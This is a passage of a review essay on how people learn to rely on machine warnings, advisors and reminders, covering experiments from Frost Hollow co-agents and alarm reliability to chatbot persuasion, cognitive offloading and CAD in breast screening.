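Racing the wind was a poor bet unless he knew the delay well. If he needed two more seconds to fill the gauge, staying would gain him two seconds of heating compared with leaving if he succeeded, but lose him almost 25 seconds' worth if he failed. On average, staying was better only if he was more than 92% sure of finishing before the wind came, except near the end of a trial, when unbanked heat was about to become worthless anyway.

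The logs partly support his account. They show 14 occasions on which he banked a point after a vibration and before the wind, 13 of them with the trace. Brenneis and colleagues consider this a possible sign of strong trust, but point out that the trace also gave him more notice than he needed, and so more time to race. The count also includes only races he won. If he stayed after the vibration and the wind took his heat, he banked no point and the attempt was not counted. The 14 cases therefore show that he sometimes raced successfully, but not whether racing helped him overall.

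It is unclear how far any of this applies to other people. The participant knew in detail how both co-agents learned, which could help him tell whether a warning was late because the co-agent was still learning or because the schedule had changed. Brenneis and colleagues think the checksum use is probably confined to people familiar with this kind of agent. That may be too cautious, since someone could learn that a buzz always comes slightly late without knowing why. The wandering attention and the racing seem to need even less expertise. The participant was also a researcher, and he had written some of the questions he answered about his own strategy, so he was more likely than most people to notice such uses and think them worth recording.

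### When the partner is also a machine

In the companion papers, a second learning program replaced the human in a simplified Frost Hollow, a row of seven positions. This program learned where to move by trial and error. It could sense its position, its heat and whether the wind was blowing, but it could not keep time. It earned nothing on the standard version of the task without a co-agent, but Butcher and colleagues found that with one it often earned nearly as much as with an "oracle" given the exact timing of the wind.

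One co-agent in these experiments had no representation of time. Its prediction ran backwards, indicating that the wind was near just after it had passed and weakening as the next wind approached. With a suitable learning rate, its partner still earned about as much as programs paired with the other learning co-agents. The partner had no built-in interpretation of the signal, so it could learn to use any regular pattern.

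Even perfect warnings from the oracle could lower the program's score. When Pilarski and colleagues reduced the heat needed for a point, the program could do well on the fixed schedule by going to the warm spot and staying there. It then earned fewer points with the oracle than with no co-agent. The researchers think this is because learning to ignore a signal is harder than learning without one.

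On the fixed schedule, programs did better with the precise timing of the bit cascade, but the human participant made more use of the cruder trace. A more accurate signal was therefore not always more useful to its recipient.

### Later studies

In the Frost Hollow, the wind blew whether or not the participant stepped out, so the co-agent always had new examples to learn from. Many real warnings are meant to prevent the event they predict, so successful warnings can leave a machine with fewer examples. Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023), in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, studied this problem with a robot arm that had to swing from side to side without touching the walls of its workspace. A single participant steered the arm while facing away and listening to white noise, with only a sound to warn of a predicted contact.

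When the warnings worked, the arm stopped touching the walls, and the co-agent gradually learned from the safe swings to predict no contact. Its prediction fell below the warning threshold, so it gave no warning and the arm hit the wall again. A learning method designed to predict what would happen if the arm kept going did not solve the problem. Basing the warning on the prediction for a position slightly ahead of the arm helped, although the participant still made one contact with the longest look-ahead tested. With a co-agent like this, a person who had learned to take silence to mean safety could be in most danger after a long run of success.

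Parker later tested learned warnings on people who were not experts. The University of Alberta's *Can you really collaborate with a robot?* (2024) describes the experiment, in which 16 able-bodied participants used a simulated prosthetic arm to move a flexible cup without crushing it. All of them first did the task without feedback. Half then heard a beep whenever their grip was strong enough to crush the cup. The other half used an arm that could learn to warn them in advance, but only after a cup had been crushed.

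The learned warnings guided people less well than the fixed ones, but people liked them better. Parker suspects that participants became invested in the arm because they could hear it improving. In his thesis, *Learning to Partner*, Parker (2024) argues that signals that adapt during use could encourage people to engage more deeply with a device. If so, people may start to depend on such a signal before it performs well enough to justify that, as the Frost Hollow participant thought he had.

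A learning machine can get worse, and people notice when it does. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) had 60 people each teach a robot 25 household objects over five sessions. When the robot forgot objects it had learned, people rated it significantly less trustworthy, competent and usable as the sessions went on. The robot gave them no warnings, so they had no cue to check a count against or to race.

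Brenneis and colleagues recommended a larger study that would include people with no experience of learning machines. They suggested giving participants an optional, demanding second task to do while gathering heat. The time participants spent on it would show how much they relied on the co-agent for timing. No such study appears to have been published.

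## Laboratory experiments on learning an advisor's reliability and using it as a check

The Frost Hollow participant knew how his co-agent learned. Larger laboratory experiments test whether people without such knowledge can learn how reliable an advisor is. Most can, at least roughly, if they find out soon after each signal whether it was right. How they use what they learn depends on whether they can check the advice and how busy they are.

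### Alarms that people cannot check

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to was close to the share that were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or none.

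Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right in 62.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), but she would be right in 75% of cases if she responded to every alarm.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied a wider range of alarms in four experiments with 256 participants. In a simulated chemical plant, participants did sums to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light indicated a faulty container and a green light a sound one. The system always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones, but the researchers varied how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90% across five groups. Participants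 practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision. Their estimates of the system's performance were usually close to the actual figures, which the researchers then told them.

In the first experiment, 56 students had to decide whether to send each container for rework and had no way to check it. In the groups where 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 participants responded to nearly all of them. In the groups where half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all. Those who responded to some tended to respond too often. In the group where half of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to an average of 66%.

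In what researchers call the cry-wolf effect, people start to ignore alarms after many false ones. Doing so made sense under this experiment's scoring, which gave two points for a right decision and took away two for a wrong one. Participants also completed more orders in the groups with mostly false alarms. In a real plant, however, a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm, so ignoring alarms could be dangerous.

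### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed whether a container was really faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders. Nobody in the groups with mostly false alarms now ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Even where nine in ten alarms were false, the most common response was to check.

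Participants made the best decisions when alarms were least reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% of alarms were true, but to 82% when 70% were true, because those in the 70% group more often acted without checking.

Checking took time away from ordering, and participants lost more points that way than they gained. At the pace of the first experiment, eight seconds of ordering was worth about one point. Where one alarm in ten was true, checking an alarm earned an average of only 0.4 points more than ignoring it (2 versus 1.6). The same calculation applies where nine alarms in ten were true, but participants there more often complied without checking. They accepted a 10% risk of needless rework but not a 10% risk of missing a fault, although the penalties were equal. The chemical-plant story may have made a miss seem worse. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that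 people may find a mistake easier to accept if they made it by following an alarm rather than by ignoring one.

Workload mattered more than the effort of checking. When the researchers nearly doubled the time a check took, 60 new participants checked only slightly less. When they gave another 60 a third task, three of the 12 people in the group with the fewest true alarms ignored more than 90% of their alarms. People with the third task also checked the green light less. In the group where it was right 93% of the time, they checked about 9% of green lights, compared with about 40% under the lighter workload. The alarm system was equally accurate under both workloads, so a designer could not have predicted how often people would check from its accuracy alone.

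People also combine warnings with what they have learned about the task. In *Self-initiated and respondent actions in a simulated control task*, participants watched three stations that needed attention at different rates. They adapted to both these rates and the quality of the warnings.

### How false alarms affect trust in silence

In theory, people's trust in an all-clear should depend on how often the all-clear is right, not on how often the alarm is right. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this with 60 students who looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits. In two of the four blocks of trials, a light first came on, red to signal that there was a 3 or green to signal that there was none. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial.

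In two groups, the green light was right 90% of the time, but the red light was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Participants with the more accurate red light became less inclined to report a 3 after a green light. For those with the less accurate red light, the green light had no detectable effect. But in the other two groups, the accuracy of the green light did not affect how people responded to the red light.

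False alarms can therefore make people disregard an all-clear that would help them. Participants in all four groups did worse than they would have by simply following the lights. In the last block, the groups with the better lights reached a sensitivity (d′) of 2.39, compared with 3.03 for the lights alone.

Manzey and colleagues saw no such effect. In their first experiment, participants relied on the green light whenever it was right at least 86% of the time, regardless of how many alarms were false. But these participants had no other evidence about a container, whereas Wiczorek's could check the grid themselves. Wiczorek and colleagues also held the accuracy of one light constant while they varied the other, so theirs is the cleaner test.

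Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo with monitoring systems that were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. People with more reliable systems noticed fewer of the failures that the system missed, and this did not improve over three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

They could still be safer overall. If a system catches 99.7% of failures and its user catches none of the rest, 0.3% go unnoticed, compared with 6.5% if the system catches 87% and the user catches half of the rest. Onnasch and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, in which person and system together did better the more reliable the system was. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the system than without it.

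Onnasch and colleagues gave 65 students a simulated flight task, either with alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of failures or with no alarms. All the groups with alarms detected failures better than the group without. But to get this benefit, the group with the least reliable alarms had to give the gauges more attention, and it did relatively worse on another task.

People's own work can also make what they have learned about an alarm out of date. Meyer and Bitan point out in *Why better operators receive worse warnings* that operators affect how often the events they are warned about occur. With the chemical plant's alarm system, 46% of alarms are true if 30% of containers are faulty. If a skilled operator prevents most faults, so that only 5% of containers are faulty, fewer than 10% of alarms are true. She may think the alarm has got worse, when the share of true alarms fell only because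 there are fewer faults.

### Learning when an AI's confidence is misleading

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to their answers, and the scores are often too high. Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn to correct for this in *Learning to Trust* (2026). Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI judged most numerous and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was right and immediately saw the answer. There were in fact equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

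The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence differed:

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

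People corrected for most of the overconfidence within 50 trials, or about nine minutes. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into her own estimate v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her baseline trust and w is her sensitivity to the stated confidence. After each trial she compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. She then changes b by a fraction of the difference, and w by a fraction of the difference multiplied by the log term on the right.

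On average, participants began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they expected an answer the AI gave with 90% confidence to be right 89% of the time. At the learning rates estimated for the overconfident group, one wrong answer at this confidence would lower that estimate to 82%. It would also reduce trust in the AI's less confident answers, lowering the estimate for an answer with 50% confidence from 65% to 55%.

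In this model the effect of an early error fades as new outcomes arrive. But Li and Steyvers' participants had to judge the AI on every trial. Someone put off by an early mistake may stop consulting the AI and miss the successes that could change her mind. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments by Dietvorst in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even when they had noticed that it outperformed a human forecaster.

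People may also fail to notice that a system has improved. Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, found that on tasks with a correct answer, people who gave a system corrective feedback came to trust it less and think it less accurate, whether or not it got better in response. This effect did not appear when the feedback was a matter of opinion. Perhaps correcting a system draws attention to its mistakes.

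Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Those who failed ended up treating the score as uninformative. This was better than taking it at face value, but using it correctly could have made them right about 97% of the time. A nurse who took frequent alarms as a sign of a healthy, active baby would have to make a similar reversal. The experiment suggests that many people can learn to do this with quick feedback, but that many others won't.

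### Learning from conversations with a language model

A chatbot can also argue for its answer, which might keep people from noticing that it is often wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 two-option reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer in each conversation. In the first four conversations, this answer was always right for one group, right half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

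When the always-right assistant disagreed with students, 80% of them adopted its answer in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the always-wrong assistant, the share fell from 56% to 35%. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. The assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 95% of students, and the one that had been wrong in all four still persuaded 61%. Given how unsure the students were, about 40% would have switched by chance.

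When a question has two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the answer it doesn't give must be correct. After four wrong answers, someone who began with no view of the assistant's accuracy should have estimated about a one in six chance that its fifth would be right. As with reversed confidence, many people seem to find it hard to treat advice as evidence for the opposite answer.

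Students also had little protection when an assistant they had good reason to trust suddenly gave a false answer. Of the 24 students whose otherwise perfect assistant gave a false fifth answer, 96% adopted it.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with 128 students but without feedback, the learning disappeared. Across their experiments, people with feedback followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

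In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues compared conversations to bare statements such as "The correct answer is: A". Conversations persuaded more people, but a good record did not make them significantly more persuasive than it made the bare statements. The students may therefore have learned a simple rule about whether to follow the assistant, rather than how to tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

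### Judging an advisor by how often it agrees

People who get no feedback can still compare the advice with their own opinion. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), Lu and Yin found that people who knew nothing about a model's accuracy relied on it more if it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about.

This method could not have worked in Jones and colleagues' experiments. In the first four conversations, every assistant agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, whether it was always right or always wrong, so a student who judged the assistants by agreement would have rated them all the same. Counting only the questions the students felt sure about would not have helped either, because by design they had got half of these questions wrong, despite an average confidence of 91%.

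More generally, agreement can be a poor guide to an advisor's accuracy. Suppose someone answers yes/no questions correctly 60% of the time, and her errors are independent of her advisors'. She will agree with a 90%-accurate advisor 58% of the time and with a 60%-accurate one 52% of the time. The advisors differ by 30 percentage points in accuracy but only six in agreement, which she could easily miss. If she is right less than half the time, the better advisor will agree with her less often. An advisor that shares her errors, like the paralegal's chatbot, will seem best of all.

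Agreement is more informative for people who are good at the task, though they need advice least. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with the same two advisors in 82% and 58% of cases. This may explain why, in some earlier experiments that Jones and colleagues cite, people learned without feedback that a human advisor was much less accurate than they were.

A low opinion of an advisor may not stop people from following it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and ranked them again. People whose first ranking was farther from the AI's judged its advice less correct but moved further towards its ranking. They had more room to move, which could explain part of the difference. The stocks had no objectively correct ranking, so the study can't show whether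 these people made worse choices.

### Using advice to check a decision

Inkpen and colleagues directly asked 58 players of Stall Catchers how they had used an AI's advice. In this online game, volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. After 20 practice videos, participants judged 40 alone, 40 with a simulated AI and the correct answers, and 40 with the AI but no answers.

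The AI was right 75% of the time in all three versions. One version missed stalls and gave false alarms equally often, one missed many stalls but gave few false alarms, and one caught nearly every stall but gave many false alarms. Participants' average accuracy rose from 66% alone to 73% with the AI in the last stage.

The most common strategy, which 19 players described, was to follow the AI when they were unsure. Ten used it to check their decisions or rewatched a video if it disagreed. Six ignored it, and five acted mainly when it indicated a stall. The other 18 gave answers that did not fit these groups.

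Ten of 58 is a small share, but it suggests that people don't need to know how a machine works to use it as a check, as the Frost Hollow participant did. Inkpen and colleagues do not report these ten players' accuracy, so it is unclear whether checking helped them.

Among 11 players of medium skill who followed the AI when unsure, four of the five with the balanced AI got worse. Both players whose AI rarely mistook a flowing vessel for a stalled one improved. All four whose AI caught nearly every stall also improved, and they ended up more accurate than the AI. Players working alone correctly identified 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so the AI that caught nearly every stall was strong where they were weak. This fits the theory that advice helps most when person and machine make different errors, but the groups are too small to be good evidence for it.

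The six players who ignored the AI were all of medium skill, and four of them got worse. Two of those four dropped by five percentage points, which is two videos out of 40 and could easily be chance. No comparison group did the last stage without an AI, so we cannot tell from the drop whether ignoring it was a mistake.

Inkpen and colleagues quote two players who rechecked a video when the AI indicated a stall. Both had the version of the AI that gave few false stall recommendations. In each stage, 11 of its 12 stall recommendations were right, so a second look was worthwhile. But it labelled another 28 videos as flowing, and nine of these contained a stall. Someone who rechecked only after a stall recommendation would have given those nine no extra attention.

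Few players seem to have known this. After 80 videos with the AI, 72% said they were unsure or did not know what kinds of errors it made, and most thought it made both kinds equally often, whichever version they had. People can evidently settle into a way of using advice before they know what kinds of errors it contains.

An advisor that has already seen a person's decision is less useful as a check. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two assistants based on a language model. Their 21 participants built a portfolio of investment funds for a fictional, rather cautious 40-year-old. RecommendAI suggested funds directly. ExtendAI asked participants to write down their plan and reasons, then returned this text with its comments inserted in bold.

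ExtendAI fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas with less effort, and participants were evenly split on which they preferred. ExtendAI made people think first, so they could not just copy its answer. But its comments were not an independent second opinion, because they started from the participant's own reasoning. People can easily take such feedback as confirmation, especially where it contains no objection. A person who wants an independent check would do better to write down her plan, ask the AI for its own proposal without showing it the plan, and compare the two.

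### What short experiments leave out

These experiments compress months of experience into minutes or hours. Because Li and Steyvers' AI was wrong half the time, participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. In ordinary work, a miss may occur only once in a thousand cases, or even less often. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent, and they did not test whether people remember what they have learned after a break. Their participants also could not judge the dots for themselves. At work, being able to judge a case independently could help people catch the AI's errors, or it could tempt them to judge the AI by whether it agrees with them.

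The stakes were also low. Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each correct answer, and participants lost two points for each fault they missed in the simulated plant. People might check more if a mistake could injure someone, and less after several months in which every check had confirmed what the machine indicated.

Most importantly, participants could usually do only what the researchers had planned for. Those in the chemical plant experiment could comply with an alarm, ignore it or check it, but they had no rounds to time by the alarm and no patients to reorder. Inkpen and colleagues discovered several uses only because they asked an open question at the end.

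## Experiments on letting a system remember or keep track

An alarm can remind someone of a task that has nothing to do with what the alarm detects. A nurse might learn that a certain monitor usually beeps around the time her medication round is due, and stop watching the clock. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people use external aids to remember things, but nearly all of them use tools meant for that purpose, such as lists and reminders. Unlike a reminder, which goes off when its user has asked for it, an alarm goes off when a machine detects something, and its makers can change it without knowing that anyone relies on it to time a medication round.

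Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) treats setting a reminder as one form of offloading, alongside actions like tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. It covers what leads people to offload and how doing so affects their thinking afterwards.

### Choosing between memory and reminders

To find out whether people use reminders too much, researchers need to know how much would be best. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, used a task that lets researchers work this out. Six numbered circles appear in a box on a screen, and the participant drags them in order to the bottom edge. A new circle replaces each one that leaves, up to 15 in all. Five of the new circles are blue, orange or pink for two seconds before they fade to yellow. The participant must drag each of these five to the side of the box that matches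 its original colour when its turn comes. She can keep the colour in her head, or she can immediately move the circle next to the correct side as a reminder.

Before each trial, she chooses between 10 points for every coloured circle she gets right from memory and a lower rate, from 2 to 9 points, for every one she gets right with reminders. On half of the trials the computer decides which method she must use, which lets the researchers measure her accuracy with both. If she only wants points, she should switch to reminders when they pay more than:

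10 × (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders)

Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders should switch to reminders at 6 points. The researchers estimate from her choices where she actually switches. If she switches below 6 points, she uses reminders too often.

In the first experiment, 82 people without any training got 65% right from memory and 97% with reminders. On average, they should have switched to reminders at 6.66 points, but they switched at 5.06, a bias of 1.60 points towards reminders. At 5.06 points, they would earn about 4.9 points per coloured circle with reminders and about 6.5 from memory, so choosing reminders meant giving up about a quarter of what they could have earned.

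Participants used too many reminders partly because they underrated their memory. They expected to get 47% right without reminders, which was 18 percentage points too low. Ngai and Gilbert also describe an earlier experiment in which encouraging feedback and easy practice made people more confident and less inclined to use reminders, although they remembered no more than before. People also use fewer unnecessary reminders when good choices earn them money, which suggests that they use reminders partly to avoid the effort of remembering. For someone who finds remembering tiring, avoiding that effort may be worth losing a few points.

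People are better at choosing what to offload than how much to offload. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), participants had to learn word pairs and could save some of them on a computer. They saved the hardest ones.

It is less clear whether feedback helps. Another 82 people in Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment predicted their score before each of five practice trials and saw their actual score afterwards. Their bias towards reminders was only 0.81 points. But in a second experiment with 416 people, the bias was 1.13 points among those who had the same training and 0.79 among those who had no training.

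The second experiment did find that trained people switched closer to their own best point, whether they had been using too many reminders or too few. The average distance fell from 2.42 points to 1.99. But Ngai and Gilbert had not preregistered this measure, and the difference between these two groups would not have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test. In an earlier study, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, nine practice trials improved people's estimates of their memory but not their use of reminders. Feedback probably helps a little, mostly by correcting people who were far off in either direction.

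In all of these experiments, people knew what they gave up by using a reminder, and the reminder almost always worked. Someone who times her rounds by an alarm doesn't know what she gives up by relying on it or how reliable it is, and she may never have decided to rely on it.

### Remembering less of what one has saved

The best-known claim about the effects of offloading comes from a 2011 paper in *Science* by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, "Google Effects on Memory". According to the summary in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, its four experiments found that people recalled less information when they expected to have access to it later, but were better at recalling where to find it. The paper also reported that hard general-knowledge questions made people think of computers.

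These findings have not held up equally well. The evidence that hard questions bring search engines to mind came from a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and take longer if the word's meaning distracts them. If the finding is right, people should be slower to name the colour of the word "Google" after a hard question. The replication found no conclusive evidence of this.

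The finding that people remember less of what they expect to look up has more support, mostly from experiments that used other methods. In several, participants wrote down a list of words, believing they could use it later. When the researchers withheld the list, these participants recalled fewer words than people who had known from the start that they wouldn't have it. Saving a picture can have a similar effect. In *Digital amnesia* (2026), people who took screenshots of artworks remembered them considerably worse than people who only looked, and *The cost of saving* also reports that taking photographs and screenshots impairs memory.

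In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people copied a pattern from one part of a screen to another. Those who offloaded more, by looking back at the original more often instead of memorising it, finished faster but remembered less of it afterwards. The effect on memory was clearest when they did not know a memory test was coming. When they knew, the results were mixed, so people may be able to limit the loss if they have a reason to.

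These experiments show that people remember less of the particular things they save, but not that years of using search engines or phones make memory worse in general.

### When a trusted reminder disappears

Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, tested whether people who use a reminder also keep in mind what they plan to do, or leave it to the reminder entirely. They had 320 students decide whether strings of letters were words. The students also had to remember four word pairs, such as DUNE and MANOR. When DUNE appeared, they had to press the space bar and type MANOR. Dupre and Ball interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about.

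In the first session, two of the three groups could see the pairs at the top of the screen as reminders when they needed them for the task. The third group never had reminders. Before the second session, the researchers told one of the first two groups that the reminders would certainly appear again and the other that there was a 50% chance. They then withheld the reminders from about half of the students who were expecting them.

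| What students expected | Thoughts about the word pairs while waiting | Correct when reminders appeared | Correct when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reminder | about 15% | 76% | 15% |
| 50% chance | about 31% | 75% | 21% |
| No reminder | about 40% | – | 24% and 29% (two samples) |

People learned through experience to stop keeping the plan in mind. In the first session, students promised reminders thought about the word pairs about as often as those who were not. The group whose reminders were certain thought about the pairs much less only after a session in which the reminders had worked. They turned their attention to the word task, and their minds did not wander noticeably more than the other groups' did. The Frost Hollow participant, by contrast, found his attention drifting when he left the timing to his co-agent.

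There is weaker evidence that complete trust leaves people worse off than having no reminder. Dupre and Ball call the difference between 15% and 29% suggestive, because a Bayesian analysis favoured a real difference by less than three to one. Surprise at the missing reminders may also have contributed to the difference.

Even if the difference is real, a student who always trusted the reminder would, on these averages, remember more overall than one who never had it, unless it failed more than about three times in four. That makes trusting it a good choice only if every failure does the same harm. A reminder that works on routine days and fails during an emergency could do more harm than we would expect from the averages.

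### When somebody alters the record

People can at least notice when a reminder is missing. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) tested whether people also notice when their own notes are wrong. In the first of three experiments, 72 students heard about 20 words and typed them into a file. The researchers switched off the screen for 30 seconds while the students counted backwards in sevens, then gave the file back and asked them to write down the words they had heard. After three rounds without changing the file, a researcher secretly added a word to it during the fourth.

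All 72 students wrote down the added word. Some doubted that they had heard it, and 19 put the chance at zero. But when the researchers told students that they might have added a word and asked which one, only 53% identified it if it was at the top of the list, and 28% if it was in the middle. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time.

It was reasonable for the students to accept the word. They had typed the file themselves less than a minute earlier, it had been correct three times, and words rarely appear in a file on their own. Like a reader who assumes an unmarked mammogram is normal, they followed a rule that is usually right but did not protect them in the unusual case.

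Some of them later remembered the added word as real. In the second experiment, 40 students took a surprise test without the file. They said the added word had been on the last list 60% of the time, compared with 66% for words that had been on it and 2.5% for new words. The comparison with new words exaggerates the effect, because the students had just read the added word and copied it out. Words from the previous list are a fairer comparison, because the students had copied those too. They wrongly assigned 40% of those words to the last list. In the third experiment, with 120 students, the figures were 48% for the added word and 35% for words from the previous list. Neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

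Someone who asks a chatbot what she decided last week is using it as this kind of memory store. It was built to answer questions, and it may rephrase or misstate the decision without anyone tampering with it. Risko and colleagues' students accepted errors even in lists they had typed themselves, which suggests that she would often accept the chatbot's error too, particularly if the answer sounded plausible and earlier ones had been right.

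She may also remember little of a report that a chatbot drafted for her, perhaps because she expects to be able to reopen it, as in the experiments on saved words, or because she never had to compose the sentences. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling half of a group of chatbot users that they will keep the draft and the other half that they will lose it, then testing everyone without it. If expected access is the cause, those told they would keep the draft should remember less.

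### Interruptions and planned actions

People also forget plans because they are distracted. In *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, Gilbert interrupted an earlier version of the circle task with an arithmetic question. The interruption made participants who had to rely on memory forget more of the special circles. Among participants who could set reminders, those he interrupted set more reminders and forgot no more circles than those he didn't interrupt.

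Air traffic controllers face a similar problem when they have to remember to treat one aircraft differently a minute or two later. In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) had 78 students manage a simulated sector. When an aircraft left the sector, it flashed, and the student clicked on it and pressed a key to hand it over to the next controller. In each five-minute trial, the student had to remember to press a different key for one aircraft, between 37 and 117 seconds after receiving the instruction. In half the trials, the researchers interrupted this wait with 27 seconds of work on another sector.

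The longer students had to wait, the more often they forgot, but the interruption made no difference. Holding the plan in mind while they waited made students less accurate at detecting conflicts between aircraft and slower at making routine handovers.

Wilson told PsyPost, in *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory*, that interruptions in an earlier experiment had substantially increased the risk of forgetting to return to an unfinished task, but not the risk of forgetting to depart from a routine. A likely explanation is that the flashing aircraft drew students back at the right moment, while nothing on the screen pointed to the unfinished task. The flash was a prompt for the ordinary handover, but it could also remind students that this aircraft was an exception.

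Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warn that frequent alarms requiring no action can also make a controller forget something she had planned to do. An alarm that reminds her of one task might therefore make her forget another.

### When people turn an advisor into a reminder

There is very little experimental evidence on whether people make reminders out of signals meant for something else. The closest experiment tested whether people invent reminders at all. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, gave 363 people a version of the circle task in which three of ten circles had to go to an unusual side. They told 188 of them that moving these circles near the correct side beforehand might help. They did not tell the other 175 this, but had them drag each circle across a "battery"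 to charge it during practice, so that they knew circles could be moved.

The people who had not been told used position as a reminder for about 39% of the special circles, compared with 53% for those who had. In both groups, less confident people set more reminders, regardless of how good their memory was. Many people can evidently work out without being told that equipment can serve as a memory aid, as plant operators do when they rearrange their displays to hold a reminder. But a circle stays where its user puts it, whereas an alarm goes off according to its own rules, and the user has to learn from experience that it happens to coincide with something she needs to do.

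A direct test could use a simulated plant, where participants would watch for faults with the help of an alarm. They would also have to open a valve every few minutes, a task that nobody would connect with the alarm. For one group, most alarms, including the false ones, would happen to sound just before the valve had to be opened. A second group would have equally accurate alarms at unrelated times, and a third would have the same alarms as the second, plus an ordinary reminder to open the valve. After an hour, the researchers would remove the false alarms for everyone and switch off the third group's reminder.

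If people in the first group had learned to use the alarm as a reminder, they would at first open the valve more punctually than the second group, then forget it more often after the change. Comparing them with the third group would show whether people who find a reminder themselves stop keeping the plan in mind as completely as the third group does. The change would also make the alarm more accurate, so a test that counted only missed faults and false alarms would record an improvement even if people forgot to open the valve more often.

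## Breast screening: trials, observation and eye tracking

Most participants in the laboratory experiments on alarms and reminders were students doing invented tasks. In breast screening, researchers have studied experienced professionals using real products, first in a large trial, then by watching them work and tracking their eye movements.

The earliest of these studies used R2 ImageChecker, a CAD product whose makers intended its prompts to draw attention to overlooked features, not to determine whether those features were cancer.

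### A trial that found no average effect

A University College London team led by Paul Taylor tested the software with 50 British readers: 30 consultant radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Two readers commonly examine each mammogram in the UK, and the team wanted to know whether a less qualified reader using the software could replace a radiologist as the second reader.

The readers judged 180 cases, 60 of which were cancers. Routine screening had found 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20. Each reader judged every case twice, at least a week apart, once with prompts and once without, and the team randomised which came first. In a training session, readers learned how often prompts appear and saw examples of cases where the prompts are often wrong. The team told them to study the films in the usual way before looking at the prompts.

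On average, the prompts made no significant difference to readers' error rates. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, report that readers missed 24.7% of cancers without prompts and 24.2% with them, and wrongly recalled 18.3% of normal cases without prompts and 18.2% with them.

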